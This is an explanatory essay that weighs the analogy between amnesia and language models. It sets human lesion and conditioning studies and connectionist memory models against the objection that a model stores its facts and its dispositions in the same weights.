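# Shared weights, separate memory systems and the amnesia analogy for language models

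## The comparison with amnesia and the objection from shared weights

Amnesia is a severe impairment of memory in a person who is otherwise alert and able to think. People with amnesia often keep fears, likings and habits after forgetting the events that caused them. Commentators have compared these patients with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a model also has tendencies that come from its training and usually cannot report their origin. An obvious objection is that a brain stores different things in different structures, whereas a language model stores everything it has learned in one set of numbers.

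The standard human example comes from the Swiss neurologist Édouard Claparède, who in 1911 described a woman with amnesia. He hid a pin in his hand and pricked her as they shook hands. Afterwards she refused to take his hand, although, as Schacter (1987) recounts in *Implicit Memory*, she did not explicitly remember the prick. According to *Implicit versus explicit memory*, she could not explain the refusal when asked.

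Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of conversations in which human raters preferred cautious answers. The model then gives cautious answers even about subjects that never came up in those conversations. If asked why, it may give a plausible reason, but it cannot identify the conversations that produced this disposition, or standing tendency.

### Two comparisons under one name

Much of the talk about amnesic language models concerns their failure to learn from experience. In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk given that June at an event run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy (2025) said that models suffer from anterograde amnesia, the impaired ability to form lasting new memories after an illness or injury. Retrograde amnesia is impaired access to memories from before it. Karpathy contrasted models with a new colleague, who gradually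 learns how an organisation works, sleeps and consolidates the knowledge. A model does not do this by default. He likened its context window, the stretch of text it can read at one time, to working memory. He recommended the films *Memento* and *50 First Dates*, whose protagonists, as he put it, have fixed weights and lose their context windows every morning.

That complaint is about what happens after training, and engineers can do something about it. In posts that Wang (2025) collected in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, Karpathy called ChatGPT's Memory feature, which keeps notes between conversations, a first and primitive mitigation.

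The comparison with Claparède's patient is about dispositions that exist without knowledge of their source, whether that knowledge was lost or never there. A notebook would not supply it, since a model could take perfect notes from the day of its release and still be unable to identify why it prefers cautious answers. A model whose weights never changed again could, in principle, cite the origin of every preference it had. Whether a model forms new memories is therefore independent of whether it can identify the source of its dispositions. The two are probably confused because Claparède's patient illustrates both. She formed no memory of the prick that she could report, but she still avoided the hand.

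Psychologists have terms for this. Schacter calls memory implicit when earlier experience helps a person perform a task that does not require recollecting that experience, and explicit when the task does require it. Related distinctions separate declarative memory, for facts and events that a person can state, from procedural memory, which is expressed in skilled or habitual performance. The phenomenon also occurs in healthy people. Kihlstrom (2020), in *Varieties of recollective experience*, gives the example of a student who knows the answer to an exam question but does not remember the lecture it came from, and compares this to source amnesia, in which a person retains knowledge but forgets the circumstances in which they learned it. Native speakers are an even more ordinary example. The survey *Unconscious knowledge* observes that most of them cannot say which rules of grammar they follow,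 though they follow them fluently and quickly spot mistakes.

So the comparison with amnesia starts from something common. What the patients add is evidence about mechanism, and the objection is about mechanism.

### What a model's weights are

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers and uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The layers mostly multiply and add, and the numbers they multiply by are called weights, or parameters. Large models have many billions of weights.

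Training sets their values. The weights start out random. The training program feeds the model a passage and checks what probability *p* the model gave to the token that actually came next. It then computes an error, or loss:

L = −log *p*

The loss is near zero when the model gave the right token a probability near one, and it grows as *p* shrinks. Calculus yields, for each weight *w*, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed a little. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

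*w* ← *w* − η · ∂L/∂*w*

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step over an enormous amount of text, in a phase that developers call pretraining. Fine-tuning then trains the resulting model further on a smaller set of data, often chosen to shape its manner and values. In the posts Wang collected, Karpathy says that pretraining is for knowledge and fine-tuning is for habitual behaviour. He adds that both work by changing the parameters, and the objection rests on this fact.

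The update rule does not reserve any weight for a particular subject. A weight is one entry in a large table of numbers, and the model applies the same table to a recipe, a proof and a love letter. Training on each passage adjusts the weights that affected the model's predictions, so the final value of any weight is a compromise among all those adjustments. A single weight therefore serves many functions, and its value alone means very little.

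The tables do come in different kinds, though. Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. Its QK projections determine which earlier tokens the model reads at a given position, and its VO projections determine what it copies from them. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each position separately, and researchers often describe them as the main store of facts. On the usual account, when a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", MLP layers supply the association between the tower and Paris, and attention carries it to the last position, where the model predicts the next word.

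### The objection and its missing premise

With this in place, the objection takes two premises and a conclusion:

1. An amnesic patient's disposition survives the loss of the episode because a brain structure that the damage spared holds the disposition.
2. A language model holds its facts and its dispositions in the same weights.
3. Therefore no loss of facts could spare a model's dispositions in the way that amnesia spares a patient's.

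The conclusion can mean two things. It may mean only that a model has no intact second structure to fall back on. That does follow from the premises, but it costs the comparison little more than an explanation: a model might still lose a fact and keep the disposition by some other route. To defeat the comparison, the conclusion has to mean that taking away the facts would take the dispositions too. For that the argument needs a further premise:

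2a. If two abilities share weights, no change to those weights can remove one ability and leave the other.

2a is false as a general claim about shared weights. In a network with only two weights, the strength of factual recall (producing a stored fact on request, without finding it in the prompt) could equal *w₁* + *w₂*, and the strength of some disposition could equal *w₁* − *w₂*, so both would depend on both weights.

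| Change | *w₁* | *w₂* | Recall | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Subtract 2 from each weight | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Subtract 1 from *w₁*, add 1 to *w₂* | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Delete *w₁* | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Subtracting 2 from each weight abolishes recall and leaves the disposition unchanged. Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when damage, or in a model an edit, impairs one ability and spares another. A single dissociation is weak evidence about how a system works, since the impaired ability may simply have been the more fragile of the two. A double dissociation, in which two kinds of damage or edit each impair the ability that the other spares, is harder to explain that way. The middle rows of the table show a double dissociation.

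Yet the toy network has no compartment for recall or for the disposition. Two abilities have separate parts when they depend on different physical components, as premise 1 assumes about the patient. They have separable directions when they share components but depend on different combinations of the weights, so that someone can change one ability without changing the other. A double dissociation can occur in either case.

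Separability also comes in degrees. If the disposition instead equals *w₁* + 0.9*w₂*, it depends on nearly the same combination of weights as recall. Abolishing recall while holding the disposition steady now requires raising *w₁* by 36 and lowering *w₂* by 40, where a change of 2 in each weight was enough before. In a real network, changes on that scale would badly damage other behaviour that depends on those weights. If one combination were a constant multiple of the other, no selective change would be possible. A defender of the objection therefore has to show that facts and dispositions in actual models depend on nearly the same combinations of weights, and showing that they share weights is not enough. Experimenters have removed individual facts from transformers while leaving much of the remaining behaviour intact, though how cleanly they have done so is disputed.

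The last row of the table gives the objection some support, because deleting a weight outright harms both abilities. The toy network loses recall selectively only under a carefully chosen edit. Strokes and infections destroy tissue without regard to combinations, so a patient's selective loss seems to require separate parts. One could fairly conclude that random damage to a model would not produce the patient's pattern. But models lose facts through further training, which changes weights in combination, and seldom through random deletion.

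A toy model with two weights also ignores the possibility that a disposition may depend on facts. A language model disposed to warn people about dangerous drug combinations has to know which combinations are dangerous. If it lost that knowledge, it would stop giving the warnings, however its weights were arranged.

### Doubts about the premises

Premise 2 is true in the sense that one file of numbers contains everything the model has learned, but facts and dispositions may still draw on different numbers within that file. If facts were stored mostly in MLP layers and a certain manner of answering mostly in attention projections, a transformer would have something like separate parts, and the objection would fail without any need to consider 2a.

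Premise 1 has respectable support. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* (Staniloiu and Markowitsch, 2012) associates procedural learning with the basal ganglia and motor areas of the brain, and memory for facts and personal events with wide networks that include limbic regions. Schacter traces the general idea to the French philosopher Maine de Biran, who in 1804 distinguished the memory that recalls ideas from a mechanical memory for movements and a "sensitive" memory for feelings.

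But separate structures are only one explanation of what patients do, and early observers proposed others. The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff, writing in 1889, thought that his amnesic patients kept traces too weak to enter consciousness but strong enough to steer their behaviour. Claparède proposed a disconnection between the memory trace and the ego. Neither account requires a second store. Schacter wrote that "implicit" and "explicit" describe a person's experience at the moment of retrieval and do not imply two memory systems, and in 1987 he regarded the choice between one system and several as unresolved. Even Staniloiu and Markowitsch, who count five long-term systems, write of "distinct, or partly distinct" anatomical foundations. If some of the human cases turn out to involve a single store, the contrast on which the objection depends weakens.

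### Lost, out of reach, or never recorded

Claparède's idea of a disconnected trace raises the distinction between storage, whether a system still holds some information, and access, whether it can use that information in a response. Dissociative amnesia shows why the distinction matters. It follows psychological trauma, and conventional structural scans show no brain damage. Staniloiu and Markowitsch, who review the condition, characterise it as a blockade of retrieval, in which the memories remain but the patient cannot reach them. Similarly, a model that fails to answer a question might have lost the fact, or might hold it in a form that this particular question does not bring out.

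Talk of forgetting tends to hide the further possibility that a model never had any memory of most of its training documents. When a training program processes a document, it adjusts the weights slightly without making a separate record of the event. A model may be able to recite a passage that occurred many times in its training data, but that is different from having a record that the text was part of the training.

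There are also human cases of this kind. Malvina Dean, the last living survivor of the *Titanic*, was two months old when the ship sank. Kihlstrom notes that having been aboard was an important part of her identity, though she couldn't remember it and knew it only as a fact about the world. A model that had read a published description of its own training would be in much the same position. Claparède's patient may be another case, since she was already ill when he pricked her with the pin and may never have formed a lasting record of it.

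The difference matters because the objection denies that a model could lose facts while keeping its dispositions. If the model never recorded the source of a disposition, it has lost nothing, and shared weights pose no difficulty. The objection applies only where a model once held a fact and then stopped producing it. To test the objection, an experimenter therefore has to first show that the model can state the fact, then remove the fact, and measure the disposition before and after the removal.

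## Patients who keep fears, feelings and habits without the episodes

The objection's first premise is that an amnesic patient's disposition survives because of a brain structure that the damage spared. Claparède's patient is not enough evidence for this, because a single faint memory trace of the kind Korsakoff proposed would also explain her behaviour. To rule out that explanation, a researcher also needs a patient with the opposite pattern, who can say exactly what happened but has not acquired the fear.

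### Fear without facts, and facts without fear

Bechara, Tranel and colleagues (1995), in *Double dissociation of conditioning and declarative knowledge*, reported both kinds of patient. They used Pavlovian conditioning, in which a neutral stimulus repeatedly comes with an unpleasant one until the neutral stimulus produces a reaction by itself. The unpleasant stimulus was a loud horn blast. The neutral stimuli were coloured slides in one experiment and tones in another, and only some came with the horn. They recorded skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly, as happens when they are startled or expect something unpleasant. They also asked each patient which stimuli had come with the horn.

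The patients had damage to the amygdala, the hippocampus or both. These structures lie next to each other deep in the temporal lobe. The brain has one of each on either side, so a clean test needs someone who has lost the same structure on both sides. Such people are very rare. Each row of the table describes one person.

| Damage, on both sides of the brain | Conditioned response to the slides and tones | Facts about which stimuli came with the horn |
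|---|---|---|
| Amygdala | Not acquired | Acquired |
| Hippocampus | Acquired | Not acquired |
| Amygdala and hippocampus | Not acquired | Not acquired |

Like Claparède's patient, the patient with hippocampal damage reacted physically to a warning without being able to describe it. The faint-trace account cannot explain the patient with amygdala damage. Bechara and colleagues report that this patient knew which slides and tones went with the horn but showed no conditioned response to them. The horn itself still made the patient sweat, so the sweat response was working and only the learned part was missing. If fear and recall drew on a single trace, and fear needed less of it, then damage severe enough to prevent the fear should have prevented the recall too.

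This is a double dissociation, and it resulted from brain damage that nobody had chosen as carefully as the edit to the two-weight network. Separate parts are therefore the natural explanation, although some modellers argue that damaging a single system in different ways could produce such patterns.

The evidence comes from only three people. Also, a lesion can show that a structure is necessary for a response without showing that the structure stores anything. The amygdala might store the association between slide and horn, or it might be a relay the brain needs to form the association or act on it, and the results in the table would be the same in either case.

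Work on mice makes it harder to say that fear has one location. Raybuck and Lattal (2011), in *Double Dissociation of Amygdala and Hippocampal Contributions*, taught mice to fear a sound by pairing it with a mild foot shock. In the "delay" version, the shock came during the last two seconds of a 30-second sound. In the "trace" version, 30 seconds of silence separated the sound from the shock. Before training, the experimenters infused muscimol, a drug that temporarily quietens nerve cells, into either the amygdala or the upper part of the hippocampus. They later measured how much of the time each mouse froze when it heard the sound.

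Mice with a silenced amygdala failed to learn the delay version but learned the trace version normally. Mice with a silenced hippocampus learned the delay version but not the trace version. Raybuck and Lattal checked that the drug had worked in the trace experiments. The mice that froze at the sound showed little fear of the box where they had been shocked, and learning that fear does require the amygdala. The results were the same whether the mice had one, two or four pairings of sound and shock. So the same response to the same sound can depend on different brain structures, according to whether half a minute of silence came before the shock. The result surprised the experimenters and may not apply to people, but it fits poorly with any scheme that assigns fears to one compartment and events to another.

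Drugs may also separate fear from knowledge in people without brain damage. National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade* describes an experiment by the psychologist Merel Kindt, who paired pictures of spiders with electric shocks. Volunteers who took propranolol, a drug for high blood pressure, still expected a shock when they saw the picture but were no longer afraid of it. Other laboratories have not always been able to repeat this result. If the result is right, a temporary chemical change can leave a person with a healthy brain knowing about a threat without fearing it, as amygdala damage did to Bechara's patient.

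### Moods that outlast their cause

In 2010 Justin Feinstein, Melissa Duff and Daniel Tranel, of the University of Iowa, showed film clips to five people with severe damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. According to Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event*, they showed sad and happy clips on different days. The sad clips included a funeral from *Steel Magnolias*, and the happy ones included practical jokes from a home-video programme. The researchers tested memory for the clips five to ten minutes after they ended. NEJM Clinician reports that they measured emotion half an hour before the clips and again 0–5, 10–20 and 20–30 minutes after them.

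After watching sad and happy clips, healthy viewers recalled about 30 details, while one of the patients recalled none (Medical Xpress, 2010). Yet all five patients cried at the sad clips or laughed at the happy ones, and they went on feeling sad or happy after they had forgotten the clips. One woman cried for several minutes at the sad clips. Afterwards she could not recall any details of them, but her sadness lasted well over half an hour.

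The patients' sadness lingered more than that of the healthy viewers. Feinstein suggested that people who do not know why they are sad cannot deal with the feeling. One patient told him that when she felt really sad, she had to "find out why", whereas she just accepted good moods. Kindt thought the data were strong but was disappointed that the team had not tested this suggestion. They could easily have done so, Kindt told National Geographic, by giving the patients a reason for their sadness. The test would have been worthwhile because, if Feinstein is right, factual memory normally helps end a feeling, and the two are less independent than the headline result suggests.

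The study is weaker evidence for a second memory system than it looks, because a mood is a temporary state, not a disposition. Someone who has been crying has an altered heartbeat, altered hormones and a wet face, any of which could prolong the sadness for half an hour without the brain having stored an association. In the same way, a person can still be trembling ten minutes after a near miss on the road without having a separate memory for trembling.

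At least the basic finding has support beyond the five patients. In *Preserved re-experience of discrete emotions*, researchers read four short stories, meant to evoke anger, fear, sadness and happiness, to 20 people with Korsakoff's syndrome and 20 healthy people. Korsakoff's syndrome is a severe memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking and a lack of vitamin B1. Half an hour later, the patients had forgotten most of the stories, but the strength of their emotions did not differ from that of the healthy group.

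*Amnesia and emotion* describes one exception, a man known as AC, who responded normally to most attempts to change his mood but reported clearly positive feelings after a procedure meant to make him sad. AC could also describe how his way of expressing anger had changed since he became amnesic, though he could not remember a single occasion, before or after, when he had been angry. He knew something about his own dispositions without remembering the events that would seem to be the evidence for it.

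### Likings that last for weeks

A liking for a particular person or tune that lasts weeks after the event that caused it cannot be a leftover mood. In *Do alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome patients acquire affective reactions?*, Johnson, Kim and Risse (1985) looked for such likings in Korsakoff patients. They compared the patients with alcoholic and non-alcoholic controls of similar age and education.

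In the first experiment, patients and controls heard unfamiliar melodies. Five minutes later they heard the same melodies mixed with new ones and said which they preferred. People tend to like what they have encountered before, and the patients' preference for the old melodies rose as much as the controls' did. But the patients were much worse than the controls at recognising which melodies they had heard.

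The second experiment is closer to everyday affection and dislike. The same people saw photographs of two men, with invented biographies that made one a "good guy" and the other a "bad guy". About 20 days later, the patients could recall almost nothing of the biographies, but about 78 per cent of them preferred the good guy, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The controls, who remembered far more, showed a stronger preference.

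This is the closest human result to the language model that prefers cautious answers and cannot identify the conversations that made it do so. The patients acquired an attitude from a text and kept it after forgetting the text. But this is a single dissociation, because Johnson and her colleagues had no patients who remembered the biographies and were indifferent to the men. A faint memory of the biographies could therefore explain the whole result, because choosing between two faces takes much less information than retelling a biography. The controls' stronger preference also suggests that remembering why one likes somebody helps to keep the liking strong.

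Clinicians have also reported attachments that grow over much longer periods. Moore and Turnbull (2022), in *Like a rolling stone*, describe psychotherapy with two profoundly amnesic men. JL, who had damage to both hippocampi and the surrounding cortex, seemed to develop a working relationship with his therapist even though he could not recall their earlier sessions. GA lost his memory at 19, when surgeons removing a cyst cut part of the fornix, a bundle of fibres that carries signals out of the hippocampus. He attended 56 weekly sessions over 18 months, and Moore and Turnbull report that he too benefited.

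Case reports by a patient's own therapist are weak evidence about memory systems, and GA's case shows that a patient can know something that staff think he doesn't. His mother died shortly after his operation. Staff at his residential unit had recorded that he was unaware of her death, but in therapy he said that he knew she was gone, though he could not remember the date and didn't think of her death when he woke each morning. His grief was partly a response to something he knew, at least some of the time. An observer who relied on the unit's record would have concluded that he was grieving without knowing she had died.

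### Habits and the striatum

Researchers have studied skills in larger samples. In rotor pursuit, a standard test, a person tries to keep a pointer on a target that moves in a circle, and improves with practice. In *Sensorimotor skill learning in amnesia*, Tranel, Damasio and colleagues gave this test to 66 healthy people and 28 people with amnesia, 15 with damage to the inner part of the temporal lobe and 13 with damage to the basal forebrain. All 28 patients learned normally.

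A habit of judgement is closer than hand–eye coordination to what people mean by a model's dispositions. Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, studied one such habit with the weather prediction task. A person sees a combination of cue cards, predicts rain or sunshine and then learns which it was. No card is fully reliable. One might go with rain three times out of four, so someone who remembered only the sunny occasion would draw the wrong lesson. A running average over dozens of trials helps, and people can build one up without remembering any particular trial.

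Knowlton and her colleagues compared amnesic patients with people who had Parkinson's disease but no dementia. Parkinson's disease disrupts the striatum, a brain structure that researchers associate with habits. The amnesic patients learned the task at a normal rate but had very poor memory of the training session. The Parkinson's patients remembered the session well but failed to learn the task. Like Bechara's result, this is a double dissociation, but Knowlton's team tested groups of patients, while Bechara had one person per lesion.

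Some of the criticism concerns what the weather task measures. In *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, Price gave healthy younger adults, healthy older adults and Parkinson's patients the weather task and a second task that required combining features that are hard to put into words. The older adults and the patients both did badly on the weather task, but only the patients did badly on the second task. Price concluded that people solve the weather task through explicit processes, such as forming and testing hypotheses, and that the second task is a better measure of implicit learning.

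This weakens Knowlton's interpretation more than her result. A person can test a hypothesis about a card over the next few trials using working memory, which amnesia largely spares, and then forget the session. If the patients did the task this way, the two groups would still differ as Knowlton reported, but the amnesic patients' good scores would be evidence of intact reasoning rather than habit, and the Parkinson's patients' poor scores would be evidence of trouble with reasoning.

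Amnesic patients may also do well because they have some factual memory left. Kumaran, Hassabis and colleagues (2007), in *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology*, tested four men with hippocampal damage and six healthy men on a different weather game. Each of eight patterns of shapes always meant sun or always meant rain, depending on how shapes were combined with each other or with positions. For example, a triangle on the left meant sun, and a square together with an ellipse meant rain. A player who attended only to single shapes or single positions could get at most 75 per cent right. The game ran for up to seven blocks of 50 trials.

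The patients did worse than the healthy men, whether the combinations involved position or only shape. They still learned something, and when the experimenters questioned them afterwards, they could state rules that matched the strategies they had used. Their remaining ability was therefore at least partly declarative, though their scores alone might have been taken as evidence of an unconscious habit system.

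The best reply to this worry came in 2005 from Peter Bayley, Jennifer Frascino and Larry Squire, who studied two patients with very large lesions of the inner temporal lobe and no measurable capacity for new declarative memory. The patients saw eight pairs of objects repeatedly and had to learn which object in each pair was correct. Healthy people learn this quickly by memorising the answers. The two patients took many weeks, and at the start of each session they could not describe the task, the instructions or the objects. But they did learn to choose correctly, which leftover factual memory cannot plausibly explain.

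The patients' learning was tied to the exact situation in which they had practised. When the experimenters changed the format of the task but kept the same objects, the patients' performance collapsed. Trained dispositions in language models, like the caution in the earlier example, are often much more flexible. If amnesia most reliably spares habits in the strict sense, then what it spares is not an especially good model of a chatbot's character.

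Timing matters for habits in people as it does for fear in mice. In 2013 Karin Foerde and her colleagues had amnesic patients learn by trial and error. The patients did normally when they found out at once whether each choice was right, but badly when they found out a few seconds later. The brain probably relies on the hippocampus to connect a choice with a delayed outcome, so adding a short pause can change which structure a task depends on.

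Hippocampal damage can also impair some implicit learning. Lesion studies reviewed in *Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage* show that damage to the inner temporal lobe impairs the unconscious learning of sequences in which each item can be predicted only from the two before it. This learning is implicit by the usual definition, since people do it without intending to and often without noticing that there is anything to learn. It may be impaired because the task, like the one given to Kumaran's patients, requires the learner to combine elements. The hippocampus may matter for combining them whether or not the person is aware of doing so.

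### Boswell's likings

These results suggest a rough division in which the hippocampus handles facts and events, the amygdala fear, and the striatum habits. A patient known as Boswell doesn't fit it. He had lost both the hippocampus and the amygdala, with damage to the inner and outer parts of both temporal lobes and to the basal forebrain. Tranel and colleagues rank his inability to learn facts of any kind among the most severe on record. Going by Bechara's evidence, he should have been unable to learn either facts about new people or feelings towards them.

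Tranel and Damasio (1993), in *The Covert Learning of Affective Valence*, found that Boswell did learn feelings about people he could not remember. Over several days, one member of staff consistently treated him kindly, another neutrally and a third unpleasantly. Afterwards he did not recognise them and could not say anything about them. The researchers then showed him photographs of the three among those of strangers and asked questions such as whom he would go to for help. He chose the kind one far more often than chance would predict and hardly ever chose the unpleasant one.

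Tranel and Damasio conclude from the case that this sort of learning does not require the hippocampus, the amygdala, the nearby entorhinal and perirhinal cortices or the higher-level cortex at the front of the temporal lobe. That inference is sound even from one patient, because a structure cannot be necessary for something a person does without it. The case does not show which structure was responsible. The striatum is one candidate, and it was presumably working because Boswell could still acquire motor skills. Regions in the frontal lobe are another.

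Bechara's third patient also lacked both structures and did not acquire a conditioned response. This is compatible with Boswell's preferences if a physical reaction to a warning signal and a lasting preference for one person over another are different things, which is plausible. Boswell also had days of contact with his three visitors, while the horn experiment was brief. Still, the comparison rules out a single emotional store that survives when factual memory fails, since "emotion" covers several kinds of learning that break down separately.

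Tranel and Damasio add that only a patient like Boswell could have shown this, because in a healthy person, or in one whose factual learning is only partly impaired, knowledge of how somebody has behaved will "contaminate" the choice. This explains why the best evidence in this field comes from one or two people at a time. If facts reliably affect the likings of anyone who knows them, then likings and factual knowledge do not operate separately in ordinary life.

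### The dispute over the gambling task

A consistently kind person is easy to tell apart from a consistently rude one, but real preferences often form from mixed experience. Psychologists have used the Iowa Gambling Task to imitate this. A player draws cards from four decks. Two decks have small rewards and small penalties, and yield a net gain over time. The other two pay larger immediate rewards, but their penalties lead to a net loss. Healthy players usually come to favour the first two.

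The published results for amnesic players conflict. In 2006 Oliver Turnbull and Cathryn Evans tested SL, a man with profound amnesia after a stroke, on three occasions, weeks apart. He played as well as healthy people or better, and what he had learned carried over between them. Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues reviewed this and related work in *Emotion-based learning* (2014) and concluded that even complex emotional learning can remain intact in profound amnesia.

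Rupa Gupta and colleagues reported the opposite in 2009. Their patients with hippocampal damage never came to prefer the good decks. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of lesion studies, reports that the patients failed equally with a six-second delay between cards and with no delay, which counts against the explanation that they forgot each result before they could use it.

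The same review compares the hippocampal patients with patients who have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. The patients with prefrontal damage tended to favour the decks with high gains and high risks, and their skin conductance hardly changed during the game. The hippocampal patients favoured no deck, even though their bodies responded to the game, with skin conductance rising both before they chose a card and after they saw the result. This finding counts against the idea that a feeling, once acquired, will guide behaviour without help from memory.

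*The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* sides with Gupta and explains why the gambling task might need the hippocampus when the ordinary weather task does not. To judge a deck, a player has to combine wins and losses of different sizes into one overall value, and disregard a recent large win that is out of line with that value. On this view, the hippocampus makes this kind of combining possible.

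Turnbull and his colleagues argue instead that players become aware fairly early of a "gut-feeling" about the decks, which is conscious but vague and does not depend on remembering particular cards. They also cite experiments in which emotional associations that people had before playing affected their choices considerably, much as a prejudice would. If people can play the game using such feelings, that would explain SL's success.

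Neither result refutes the other, partly because the patients had different brain damage. SL's amnesia came from a stroke in the area supplied by the posterior cerebral artery, while the damage in Gupta's group was centred on the hippocampus itself. SL's case shows that a profoundly amnesic person can learn from mixed rewards, provided he really had no factual memory of the decks to draw on. The results from Gupta's patients make it unlikely that people usually can when the hippocampus is gone. Whether amnesia spares a preference may depend on how complicated the experience behind it was. Simple, consistent treatment leaves a liking in nearly everyone tested, but a mixture of good and bad may do so only in some people.

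### Feelings and preferences that depend on memory

Some researchers have also asked whether amnesia alters the dispositions that people already have. In *Empathy in Hippocampal Amnesia*, Beadle, Tranel and colleagues (2013) studied three patients with hippocampal damage and three healthy people matched for age, sex and education. Families had told the researchers that patients became less able to understand others' feelings or to offer help after their injuries.

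On one questionnaire about emotional empathy, the patients averaged 22 points and the healthy group 74. The gap was smaller on the Empathy Quotient, a broader measure with a maximum of 80, where the patients averaged 47 and the healthy group 55. When the researchers tried to arouse empathy for a stranger in trouble, the healthy participants reported more empathy and behaved more helpfully, but the patients did not. Yet in Feinstein's work with the same group of patients, their sadness could last after they had forgotten the film that caused it.

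Beadle and colleagues call their study preliminary. It had only three patients, nobody had measured their empathy before they fell ill, and much of the evidence comes from the patients' descriptions of themselves. Two of the patients did have a fairly consistent idea of what they were like, as AC did of his temper. When they repeated the questionnaires after six months or more, one scored 47 and then 46 on the Empathy Quotient, and the other scored 42 and then 50. Even so, if the study is right, a person's concern for others depends partly on being able to recall and imagine particular situations, and losing the episodes can weaken the disposition.

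The same may be true of preferring one snack to another. In *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues (2019) scanned healthy people while they chose between foods and found that activity in the hippocampus rose with the time they spent deciding. Patients with hippocampal damage, given similar choices, took longer than healthy people and were less consistent. They still had preferences, but seemed to have trouble working out which of two foods they liked more when they had to choose.

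Feeling also influences memory. People recollect emotional events more vividly than neutral ones, even when their memories of them are no more accurate. Sharot, Verfaellie and Yonelinas (2007), in *How Emotion Strengthens the Recollective Experience*, traced this to a process in the hippocampus that takes time. They compared how people recollected emotional and neutral photographs after different intervals, and tested amnesic patients on the photographs. A stated fact can also produce a fear, since a person who hears that a blue light means a shock may become afraid of blue lights without ever being shocked.

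In healthy people, the structures that patients have helped researchers tell apart constantly affect one another. The patients do show that a person can have the fear without the facts, or the reverse. This is good evidence that conditioned fear and practised habits need different structures from memory for facts, though the evidence on fear comes from very few people. Nobody has shown where likings are stored, and empathy may not fully survive amnesia. Premise 1 is true of some dispositions and remains a conjecture about others, including those that most resemble a language model's.

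Nearly all of these patients learned their responses after their injury. The patient who sweated at the slides never formed a lasting record of the horn, and Boswell never formed one of his visitors. So neither lost a fact they had once known while keeping the disposition that went with it, which is the kind of loss the objection says a model could not undergo. Bakkour's patients come closer, since their tastes in food presumably dated from before their amnesia, and those tastes survived in a less reliable form.

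## Single-network models that reproduce amnesia

In the 1980s, some psychologists who simulated memory with small neural networks faced a version of the objection from shared weights. Learning in these networks changes the strengths of connections, now called weights, and each memory is stored in connections that also store others. If all memories are stored in the same connections, it is hard to see how brain damage could destroy some and spare others. McClelland and Rumelhart tried to explain this in *Amnesia and Distributed Memory* (1986).

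They thought there was evidence both for and against a separate store for recent memories. People with damage to the inner temporal lobes typically lose recent memories and keep older ones, and if they recover, many of the lost memories return. This suggests that recent memories are kept in a separate compartment that the patient temporarily can't get into. But even severely amnesic people learn slowly from repetition. H.M., who became amnesic after surgeons removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes, often apologised to people for not recognising them. He had learned that his memory was bad, though he could not recall any occasion when it had failed him. One would expect a network that superimposes its memories to learn like this, because whatever many experiences have in common builds up even if each leaves only a faint trace.

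### A clamp for new memories

McClelland and Rumelhart kept the single store and let the memories in it differ by age. In their model, learning adds new receptors, the structures through which one nerve cell acts on another, to a connection. Each receptor must be held in place at three sites. At first a hypothetical substance called gamma (γ) holds it there, much as a clamp holds a joint until the glue has set. A receptor works only if each of its sites has either set or currently holds a molecule of gamma, and a site can set only while gamma occupies it. The hippocampus supplies gamma to the places where the brain stores memories, and damage to the hippocampus cuts the supply.

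The probability that an unset site holds gamma depends on the concentration of gamma:

*p* = γ / (1 + γ)

A receptor with *u* unset sites then works with probability *pᵘ*. For a healthy brain, McClelland and Rumelhart set γ to 1, which makes *p* equal to 0.5. A new receptor has all three sites unset, so it works with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. To simulate amnesia, they cut γ to one ninth, which lowers *p* to 0.1 and the probability that a new receptor works to 0.1³ = 0.001. The amnesic brain adds as many receptors as the healthy one, but only one in a thousand works, compared with one in eight.

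The same formula gives the figures for older receptors, some of whose sites have set.

| Sites that have set | Chance of working, healthy (γ = 1) | Chance of working, amnesic (γ = 1/9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Amnesia weakens a newly formed memory trace by a factor of 125 but does not affect a fully consolidated one, even though both may be stored in the same connections.

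At the rate McClelland and Rumelhart chose, a site that always held gamma would have roughly an even chance of setting within a year. A receptor with no set sites has a 1.5 per cent chance of disappearing in any hour, so a trace that never began to set would shrink to about a hundred-thousandth of its strength in a month. Fully set receptors disappear at about 7 per cent a year. With these figures, a healthy person's memories weaken steadily as the memories age, while an amnesic person's memories are strongest for events two or three years back. Patients who had received electroconvulsive therapy for depression showed a similar pattern in a 1975 experiment, remembering recent events less well than events from three to five years earlier.

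The model also allows for recovery. McClelland and Rumelhart simulated amnesia by lowering gamma, then restored it. Memories that were at least a year old when the amnesia began came back almost completely, even after a year of low gamma. Memories from the day of the injury were mostly lost after a month, much as people with head injuries often never remember what hit them. The same drop in gamma can therefore make some memories temporarily inaccessible and destroy others that haven't had time to consolidate.

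Gamma is invented, and McClelland and Rumelhart called the binding of receptors the most speculative part of their account. They chose the rates to fit the data, and they calculated the strength of traces directly instead of running the mechanism in a working network. The model also gets one time scale wrong. In some studies, amnesic patients start to forget faster than healthy people within hours, but in the model the difference takes about ten days to appear. McClelland and Rumelhart thought a second, quicker phase of setting might fix this.

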